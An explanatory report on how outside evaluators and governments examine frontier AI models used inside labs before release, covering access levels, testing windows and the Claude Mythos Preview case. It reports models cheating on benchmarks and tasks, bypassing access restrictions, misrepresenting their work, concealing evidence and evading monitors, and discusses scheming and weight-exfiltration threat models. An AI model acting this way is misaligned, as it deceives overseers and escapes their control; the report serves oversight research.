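# Outside scrutiny of AI models used inside frontier labs before release

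## What internal deployment is and why outsiders want to examine it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build these models and also use them heavily. Their staff often use a new model for weeks or months before customers can buy it, to write code, run experiments and prepare the next model. Some models never go on sale. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model it developed, whether or not the public can use it too. Release is when the company makes the model available to customers or the public.

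Outside scrutiny of AI models has mostly focused on their release. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a study of American and European rules, Kwon and Casper (2026) observe that a product on the market generates signals its maker does not control, including user reports, independent research, press coverage and attention from rivals. A model that runs only inside a company generates none of these, so governments and the public know little about it beyond what the company tells them. Researchers and evaluators have therefore asked to examine models inside the companies, and the terms of access have become contentious because the companies worry about security and trade secrets.

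### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions, carry out longer tasks and refuse harmful requests. Along the way, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that a company can use a system at any stage of its safety training, including before adding the safeguards that customers will encounter.

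Internal use then overlaps with further development. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes weeks or months of testing and revision inside the company before a possible release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public got it, according to Stix and colleagues. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's research work. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR attributed much of the speed-up in that work to unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. METR's chart dates each internal model by the day when most Anthropic employees could use it, as Brinton notes in *If it's not safe for the public*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

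Outside testing usually falls near the end of this path. Apollo Research writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often tested the final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. Evaluators give the model questions or scenarios and check its responses for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or for misbehaviour such as lying. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests that leads up to the decision on release. This cycle informs the decision to offer the model to customers, but the company's employees may have been working with the model for months before the cycle begins.

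The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has suggested repeating tests whenever a model outperforms the previous best during training or deployment. Evaluators would also test again after a developer made a significant change to the system, such as connecting it to new tools.

### Two definitions

Researchers define internal deployment differently. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", wording they adapt from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the exclusivity condition. They define an internally deployed model as one that a lab uses for privileged tasks, meaning tasks that materially shape its research, development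 or operational infrastructure. They list AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, model evaluations, safety research, and maintaining core infrastructure.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows why the choice of definition matters. OpenAI sells Codex to customers, and says its research team also used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Under the exclusive definition, a new version of Codex is an internal deployment only until customers receive it, even if OpenAI's researchers keep using it for the same work with the same permissions. Under the privileged-task definition, that continued use would still count as internal deployment. A reporting duty based on the exclusive definition would therefore end at launch, even though an error or an act of sabotage by the model could still affect its successor.

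Charnock and colleagues argue that most concerns about internal use depend on how much autonomy the model has inside the company and what controls surround it, not on whether outsiders can buy it. They propose a separate term, "unreleased model," for a model that only or almost only its developer can use. They acknowledge that such models raise a distinct problem, because outsiders who cannot measure a model's abilities cannot estimate what a thief could do with it.

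The exclusive definition still has some merit, because secrecy is central to one of the two dangers on which Stix and colleagues concentrate, that a company could gather economic and political power from a system nobody else knows about. But the definition doesn't fit current practice well. Kwon and Casper, who adopt it, open their paper with Claude Code, a coding tool that Anthropic uses internally and also sells. The privileged-task definition suits the question of what an AI system could do to the company's own research, and "unreleased model" can be kept for the question of how far the public lags behind.

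### What sets internal use apart

Stix and colleagues separate internal from external deployment by three features: the system and its safeguards, privileged access, and privileged application.

Companies usually restrict what a public model will do by training it to refuse harmful requests and by filtering its inputs and outputs. Some or all of these safeguards can be missing inside the company. Researchers work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, because refusals interfere with research and safeguards often reduce capability. Stix and colleagues add that a company has less reason to spend on safeguards for internal users, since its reputation with customers is not at stake. Kwon and Casper note that a public chatbot cannot execute code on the company's servers. An internal system may have permission to read the code base, including the parts that implement security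 and oversight, write the code that trains later models, and run that code without human approval.

Much of this was conjecture when Stix and colleagues wrote. They called their account of safeguards speculative and said there was no public evidence about the permissions internal systems had. Slightly more is public now. Kwon and Casper state that frontier companies ordinarily use helpful-only versions for research, and OpenAI has confirmed in its account of Codex that a model has worked on training runs. It is harder to tell from such statements how strong the remaining safeguards are.

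Privileged access means being able to use a system before the public can. Stix and colleagues describe access for the whole company, perhaps with contractors; for selected teams; or for a few people such as the chief executive and the board. With narrower access, fewer people could misuse the model, but fewer could notice someone else misusing it. Access may extend to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. Anyone who can edit it can change how the system behaves for every user. Stix and colleagues cite an episode at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, when Grok 3's system prompt temporarily included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Other AI systems may also use an internal model, and in the extreme case it may have no human users.

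Privileged application is what people do with that access. In the simplest case, an employee asks for help with a query, as any customer might. In more extensive uses, the system takes over part of a workstream and a person acts on the results, or it works as a virtual employee that makes its own decisions on a whole project. Using AI for AI research worries Stix and colleagues most, because that research produces the next AI system. They fear a scheming model, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could use its place in the research process to gather resources or weaken the safety work that might expose it, and faster research cycles would leave people less time to notice. Scheming that competent remains hypothetical; the report cites only clumsy instances in controlled experiments. Kwon and Casper raise a similar concern that does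 not depend on scheming. They argue that internal use lies upstream of every public product, so decisions that no outsider can examine determine what the public will get and how soon.

### Why a test at release comes too late

In January 2025, METR argued for examining AI models earlier in a short essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR first points out that car makers crash-test their cars, toy makers check for choking hazards and drug companies run clinical trials before sale because the main danger is to the buyer. Testing AI models before sale would also be the right safeguard if the danger came mainly from malicious customers or mass adoption.

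METR also argues that a powerful model can harm people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company. It describes three ways this could happen. First, thieves may take the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as soon as they exist. METR notes that a company can stop customers from misusing a product by withdrawing it, but halting training doesn't prevent theft while the weights still exist. Second, employees may misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. Third, AI agents may pursue goals that nobody gave them. METR's examples are sabotaging further research, copying their own weights out of the company's hardware, and winning human supporters by persuasion or coercion. An agent could do some of this during training, before any employee had started to use it.

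The remaining reasons mostly concern timing. Testing a model after months of internal use cannot prevent anything that happened during those months, and it cannot fix poor security around the model's weights. METR also raises the issue of consent, since a company that develops models in secret exposes people to a risk they don't know about.

METR called release-time tests probably necessary and conceded that they can prevent many harms, such as criminals' abuse of a public model. It also asked for tests for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, forecasts of what the next model will be able to do, better security and monitoring, and public policies on internal use with stronger protection for whistleblowers. It acknowledged that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft, which bears on later disputes about disclosure.

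The argument requires only that serious harm before release be possible, and in 2025 METR cited no incident to show how likely such harm was. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents "hacked into Hugging Face", a company that hosts AI models and data sets, "while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark", as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* put it. Apollo Research holds that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo has since become one of the evaluators working inside OpenAI and has an interest in this conclusion, but the order of events supports it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment, which a test of the model alone cannot show.

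Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that internal users differ from the public. Kwon and Casper give the main argument, which is that the company controls the environment and its users are employees, so it can accept weaker safeguards in return for better performance. Defenders can add that employees are far fewer than the millions who use a public product, and that the company knows who they are, can log what they do and can dismiss them. They can also point out that the company can shut down an internal system without disappointing customers, and that it would be the first to suffer if an agent corrupted its code.

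This is a good answer to the worry about employees, and it explains why a helpful-only model in a research group need not be reckless. It is a weaker answer to the worries about the other two routes. The good character of the staff does not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking in. AI agents differ from employees because they can work in large numbers and write code faster than people can review it, and a company cannot deter them by threatening to fire them. Even among people, a single insider who can change the instructions of a widely used system can affect more users than any customer can.

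The reply also assumes that the supervision works, which outsiders cannot check without access. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR researcher, found several new vulnerabilities when he spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Anthropic, to its credit, had invited the attempt, but it had not found those weaknesses itself.

### Kinds of outside access

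What outsiders can learn depends on what the company provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time to work with it, and combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The levels are designed for testing what a model can do, so they leave out interviews and on-site work. The table lists the kinds of access in rough order of depth, alongside those levels.

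| Kind of access | What the outsider receives | What it can reveal | Access level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to a finished model | The model's answers, at best also from versions without refusal training | Obvious dangerous abilities, weak safeguards | AL1 |
| Raw chain of thought | The text the model writes as it reasons before it answers or acts | Whether a poor result reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance | AL1 |
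| Model internals | Probabilities of possible outputs, the ability to retrain the model, its internal states | Abilities and tendencies that answers alone can hide | AL2 in part, AL3 in full |
| Documents and interviews | Internal test reports, data on use, conversations with staff | How the company uses and supervises the model | Documents at every level, in growing detail; interviews at none |
| Work on the premises | Company hardware, internal systems, daily contact with staff | Whether controls operate as the company describes them | None |

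Under AL1, evaluators can query the model and also get training checkpoints, helpful-only variants, the raw chain of thought, the option of switching off safety filters, and basic information such as the system prompt. They have at least 20 business days for the work, whereas evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which refers only to "appropriate" access.

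Evaluators who can only query a model may miss rare behavior. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who asks a hundred times will miss it about 90% of the time. AL2 reduces this problem by adding log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text, so the evaluator can calculate the probability of a short answer without having to sample it. AL2 also lets evaluators fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, to draw out abilities that safety training has suppressed.

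AL3 gives evaluators full access to the model, including its activations (the internal states as it processes a request) and its gradients (the signals that steer its training). They also receive full internal test reports and more than 20 business days. Apollo Research wants this access because some models can tell a test from real use and may behave better when they detect one, a concern that has grown as models have become more capable. Their answers, and perhaps their written reasoning, are then weaker evidence, so evaluators want to examine what happens inside the model.

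Deeper access also makes a leak more harmful. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and someone with access to activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct some of its parameters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think companies can contain the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full access to the internals of a closed model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI had agreed by November to let Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, analyse OpenAI's models from inside.

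Even complete access to a model leaves most questions about internal use unanswered. An evaluator at AL3 could know what the model can do and still not know how many agents are running or who reads the alerts when one misbehaves. Documents and interviews can answer some of these questions. For its report on Anthropic, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and spoke with researchers, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could use these to estimate how fast research was moving, which it could not have learned by questioning a finished model. But the evaluator still depends on what the company chooses to share and what staff choose to say.

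Working on the premises reduces that dependence, because evaluators can look for themselves. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes an October 2026 arrangement in which six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

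## Testing shortly before release: what evaluators received and when

As late as the spring of 2024, outside testing before release was rare. METR, then called ARC Evals, had evaluated GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their launches in the first half of 2023, but there was no public sign that it had received special access to any model since. Google DeepMind had given the British institute limited access to one model. It had also let outside groups query an early Gemini 1.5 Pro "for a number of weeks", according to its technical report, quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Companies more often invited specialists to provoke harmful behaviour by hand, which they call red-teaming. OpenAI began recruiting red-teamers for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch.

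Outside evaluation picked up in the second half of 2024. METR's list of its evaluations, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024. From then until September 2026 it has eleven reports prepared in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. These partnerships did not always involve testing before release. METR published its report on GPT-4o almost three months after the launch, for example. But in September 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1-preview in the days before customers received it, and a common arrangement took shape. The company lets the evaluator send requests to a near-final checkpoint over the internet through an API, while the model stays on the company's servers, and launches the model within days or weeks.

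### How long evaluators had

Companies don't have to disclose how long outsiders spent testing a model, but many do so in its system card, a document the developer publishes about the model's capabilities, tests and risks. The table lists testing periods that developers and evaluators have stated. Most come from miclchen, who compiled the quotations with the help of an AI model, spot-checked them, and warned that models with no disclosed duration may have been treated differently.

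| Model and release | Evaluator | Time with the model | Stated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | METR, via miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | OpenAI, via miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in a single week | METR, via miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days in OpenAI's account, three weeks in METR's | OpenAI; METR, via miclchen |
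| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Access from 10 July, four weeks before release; three weeks of work | METR, via miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from 22 September | Anthropic, via miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | Anthropic, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic, via miclchen |
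| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 2 to 9 April | OpenAI, via miclchen |

The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days, though it did not say so. In a 2025 survey of companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI said the longest continuous access it had given an outside evaluator was more than two weeks, which also fits both figures. In the same survey, xAI said it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before release.

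The European Union's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Of the windows in the table, only GPT-5's could have been that long, if METR kept its access until launch day, which is unclear. The two windows for 2026 models were three working days and eight days. Both are shorter than METR's windows for o3 and GPT-5 in 2025, although the newer systems can carry out much longer tasks and so take longer to test. These few disclosures come from different evaluators, so they are weak evidence about the industry, but they don't suggest that evaluators were gaining time.

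The number of days can also overstate the time available for useful work. According to its published log, METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on 4 November 2025 and a second on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day OpenAI reported that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected the results in its report after this notice, except those it explicitly attributes to the early checkpoint. It sent OpenAI a preliminary version on 14 November, two days after learning of the possible bug.

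Apollo Research had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, with the launch set for 5 February. Apollo concluded that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in its system card, as miclchen notes, and launched the model. The release did not depend on Apollo's assessment, which shows how little leverage an evaluator has under this arrangement.

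### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, November 2025) describes three kinds of outside work. Independent evaluators apply their own methods to a model. Methodology reviewers examine how OpenAI ran a test that outsiders lack the computing power or expertise to repeat. They did this when OpenAI estimated the worst case for its openly downloadable gpt-oss models by training them to be as dangerous as possible. Subject-matter experts try the model on problems from their own field and score how much it would help a novice.

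By default, OpenAI gives testers access to models "intended to be public or production-ready". It provides more when it judges that a safety question requires it. For GPT-5, some testers got versions with fewer safeguards, while others could read the raw chain of thought. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how that access helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had trained the model. Testers could therefore sometimes see much of a model's reasoning before release, but they normally got access only to models that OpenAI planned to release.

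OpenAI offers testers payment that never depends on their results, and some decline it. METR accepts no payment. OpenAI reviews and approves publications about pre-release tests, and says it does so to protect confidential information and check facts. It also told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say on what appears in its system cards, and that testers' query rates were higher than the public's but capped. Several critical findings have been published under these terms, but the public sees only the results that the company has agreed to release.

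### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR published on 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint through an API, a "railfree" version, and access to the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a Codex setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier pilot of a broader risk report.

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To calculate it, METR's staff estimate how long each of a set of software tasks takes a skilled person, have the model attempt all of them, and fit a curve to the results. METR needs to know which successes are real, and GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by which METR means exploiting flaws in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same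 software.

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours (13 to 11,400), but removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

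The choice of how to score cheating had mattered much less seven months earlier. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that counting cheating as success raised the estimate only from about 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, and its conclusions held either way. With GPT-5.6 Sol, that choice determined the result. To settle it, METR would have needed harder tasks with fewer loopholes, not just more days of testing, and it had no time to build those tasks between receiving a checkpoint and launch.

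METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, would not make fully automated AI research possible, and fell short of "Critical", the highest danger level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety rules. METR could not base this judgement on its own measurement, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The inference is reasonable, since a sudden leap would probably have appeared in those scores too, but it depended heavily on numbers from the company METR was evaluating.

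METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had told it about misbehaviour during internal use, including attempts by the model to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence. It reasoned that a company whose monitoring catches such incidents, and which reports them, would probably catch worse ones too. But it warned that if future models misbehave much less visibly, they may have learned to avoid detection. A cleaner record would therefore be hard to interpret, because the model could be behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour more effectively. METR called the difference "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

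METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. METR understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But it noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It therefore asked readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, while calling it "an excellent step forward".

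### Government testing agreements

Governments got access to the same models through separate, voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would get access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

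Britain's institute has similar arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, as Paul Sandle reported for Reuters, but the public knows little about which models they cover. After the institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3, a parliamentary question asked whether it had received equivalent access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in January 2026 that the government gives no "running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July he told Parliament that the institute gets access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. He did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

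In May 2026 CAISI extended the American scheme to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the older agreements. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes parallel testing by the British institute. Adding Microsoft and xAI widened coverage, as xAI had told the Future of Life Institute a year earlier that it commissioned no such tests. According to The Next Web, alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos model prompted the extension, but the arrangement still had no basis in statute and gave the government no power to block a release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that an executive order in June provided for a voluntary government preview of "covered models" before any other trusted partner sees them, and that a classified threshold determines which models qualify.

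Government testers have received deeper access than the standard arrangement offers, and for longer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute received prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, and the chain of thought of the models OpenAI uses to monitor for misuse. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaboration can yield more than one-off tests before deployment.

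CAISI's experience with ChatGPT Agent supports that view. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system was built, but it attacked the product after release. It found two security flaws that let an attacker take control about half the time when combined with a trick to hijack the agent. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI might not have found the flaws if its involvement had ended at launch.

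Both projects concerned products that customers were using or would soon use. It is much less certain whether the agreements also cover models in internal use with no release date. The best evidence is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, which reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models "that remain unreleased". But a model can be unreleased because its launch is a week away, because the company is withholding it, or because the company built it only for its own staff. NIST did not name the models or mention internal use, and it describes the agreements as allowing evaluation of models "before they are publicly available", which implies that they will eventually be released.

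UK AISI has done work closer to internal use. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier companies. These attacks test a company's controls, but they do not show that the institute receives each model when staff begin to use it. None of the published descriptions makes the start of staff use a trigger for giving the institute access.

### What release triggers, and what it leaves out

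A planned release prompts the testing, and under OpenAI's contracts, findings about unreleased models are the hardest to publish. The excerpts that OpenAI published define a non-public model as one that has not reached the general public when the tester wants to publish. The model's outputs are confidential, and so is any work the tester produced by using it. A tester who finds something alarming in a model that OpenAI then decides to keep for internal use would need the company's written permission to report it. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality lapses after two years, except for trade secrets. Release loosens these restrictions, and METR says it can freely publish the parts of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that depend only on information that is now public.

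A company has good reasons for some of these terms. An unreleased model may reveal the company's research direction to competitors, and test results for a system without finished safeguards could mislead readers about the product. But the terms apply whatever the finding, and the excerpts include no general exception for a serious safety problem, apart from disclosures that a law or court order requires.

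Release-time testing also leaves evaluators to guess about the months before launch. METR tried to account for those months in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it projected how capable OpenAI's models could become over the next six months. OpenAI might already have been running similar models internally, so METR started the projection 60 days before the release. It chose that figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information that made it more confident that the time horizon would stay below 20 hours, but readers cannot check that information.

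OpenAI told METR in writing that it did not depend on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR reported that it had not verified these statements and assumed them to be true. It did not assess the broader danger of a model sabotaging its own developer, although it had considered that danger for GPT-5. METR explained that a convincing answer might require much deeper engagement with the company than this evaluation had involved.

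## Models used inside companies before release, or without it

METR had to take OpenAI's word for how much the company relied on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Outsiders also have to trust the companies for most of what they have published about internal use. The companies have been fairly open about how much of their own work AI now does, but each picks its own measure, collects its own data and decides when to publish.

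### How much research AI does inside the companies

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. To calculate it, the company counts the lines that reach production and that its records can attribute to Claude. It considers the result conservative because the records miss some of Claude's lines and because people did not write all the remaining lines by hand.

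Other figures for the same company differ partly because they measure different things. An Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share of code written by AI at 70% to 90% in January, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research doubted an earlier version of the 90% claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

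Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI is little guide to how much faster research is moving. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March it polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without any AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was lower, citing METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

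Speeding up individual researchers does not speed up research overall by the same amount, because they still need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview combined staff estimates with the company's view of how far progress depends on researchers' output, and concluded that AI had less than doubled the pace of overall progress. Individual gains would have to be roughly ten times larger to double it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

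Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took what proved to be a detour. Staff showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. The test favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

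In October 2025, OpenAI set itself the goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI itself decides whether a system meets either description.

Nobody outside the companies can convert these measures into one another, and the companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate them. Rapid automation suggests to investors that a company is ahead. However, Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automation as a danger threshold, so an estimate above that would oblige the company to reassess its risks. The figures all show the same direction of change and establish that unreleased models do a substantial part of the work, but they do not show what those models did or how closely anyone watched them.

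### Claude Mythos Preview: a day of checks, then internal use

Anthropic has published more about its internal use of Mythos Preview than companies usually do. During training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be far more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then. The company had previously let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. It added a 24-hour review for Mythos Preview because it worried that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could do damage from inside the company's systems.

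During the review, only a small group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of tools such as Claude Code, where it could act by itself. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They put the model through simulated scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, and repeated some of them while suppressing the model's internal signs that it recognised a test. They also checked whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and replayed a week of employees' requests to coding agents. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights.

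The teams found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. They also noticed that the model sometimes misrepresented its own work and was better than its predecessor at completing covert side tasks without a monitor flagging them. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and staff could use the model from 24 February 2026. Anthropic mentions no one outside the company in its account of this decision.

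The review missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. The model bypassed restrictions on its access, exposed internal material outside the company, and in rare cases tried to conceal what it had done. Anthropic believes the model was recklessly trying to finish tasks users had set, and found no sign of a hidden goal. It also admits that when it first gave the early versions to staff, it did not know how much risk they posed, and writes that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent".

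Anthropic attributes the failure to a review that did not put enough pressure on the model in long sessions of independent work. Anthropic's automated testing tool has difficulty simulating very long transcripts. Many of the worst behaviours are rare, so testers need a great many transcripts to find them. Restricting the model to a few people also reduced the variety of situations it met, and the 24-hour limit encouraged the teams to look for the most blatant problems.

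Outside evaluators working under the same conditions might well have done no better. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. At that rate, an evaluator who examined a thousand similar transcripts would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a case. An outsider could have contributed more by questioning whether one day was long enough, or by checking how much of the later use the monitors covered. Anthropic decided both matters itself. It deserves some credit for reporting the missed incidents, which outsiders would not otherwise know about.

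Staff relied heavily on the model in the meantime. Anthropic wrote in its separate risk report that people used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model. The March poll in which research staff reported a fourfold gain in output also took place before the public had heard of the model.

### When outsiders first saw Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after staff began to use it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* also reports a gap of at least six weeks. Anthropic then offered the model only to selected partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work, because it judged the model too dangerous for general sale given its hacking skills.

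METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested Mythos Preview before the announcement, and Anthropic also gave snapshots to other partners. In one test of research ability, which used an unpublished machine learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, against two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to match Mythos Preview's result. The evaluation was "severely time constrained", so Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Other testers found that it could carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours.

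Anthropic does not date these tests, and it is even less clear when UK AISI received the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which UK AISI published after the announcement, reports significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations. Anthropic describes the same kinds of exercise in its partners' hacking tests and acknowledges that government organisations tested the model. UK AISI therefore probably had the model before 7 April, but neither account gives the exact date.

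METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that ran from 16 February to 16 March, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's summary does not name the models, but from 24 February Anthropic's most capable internal model was almost certainly Mythos Preview. Separately, METR estimated in March that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. These dates limit how long the model could have been in use without any known outside evaluator seeing it.

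| Latest date by which METR had the model | Basis for the date | Days of staff use before it | Share of the 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | The pilot was already running when staff use began | 0 | 0% |
| 16 March | The pilot ended, if it included Mythos Preview | 20 | 48% |
| 31 March | The month of METR's time-horizon measurement ended | 35 | 83% |

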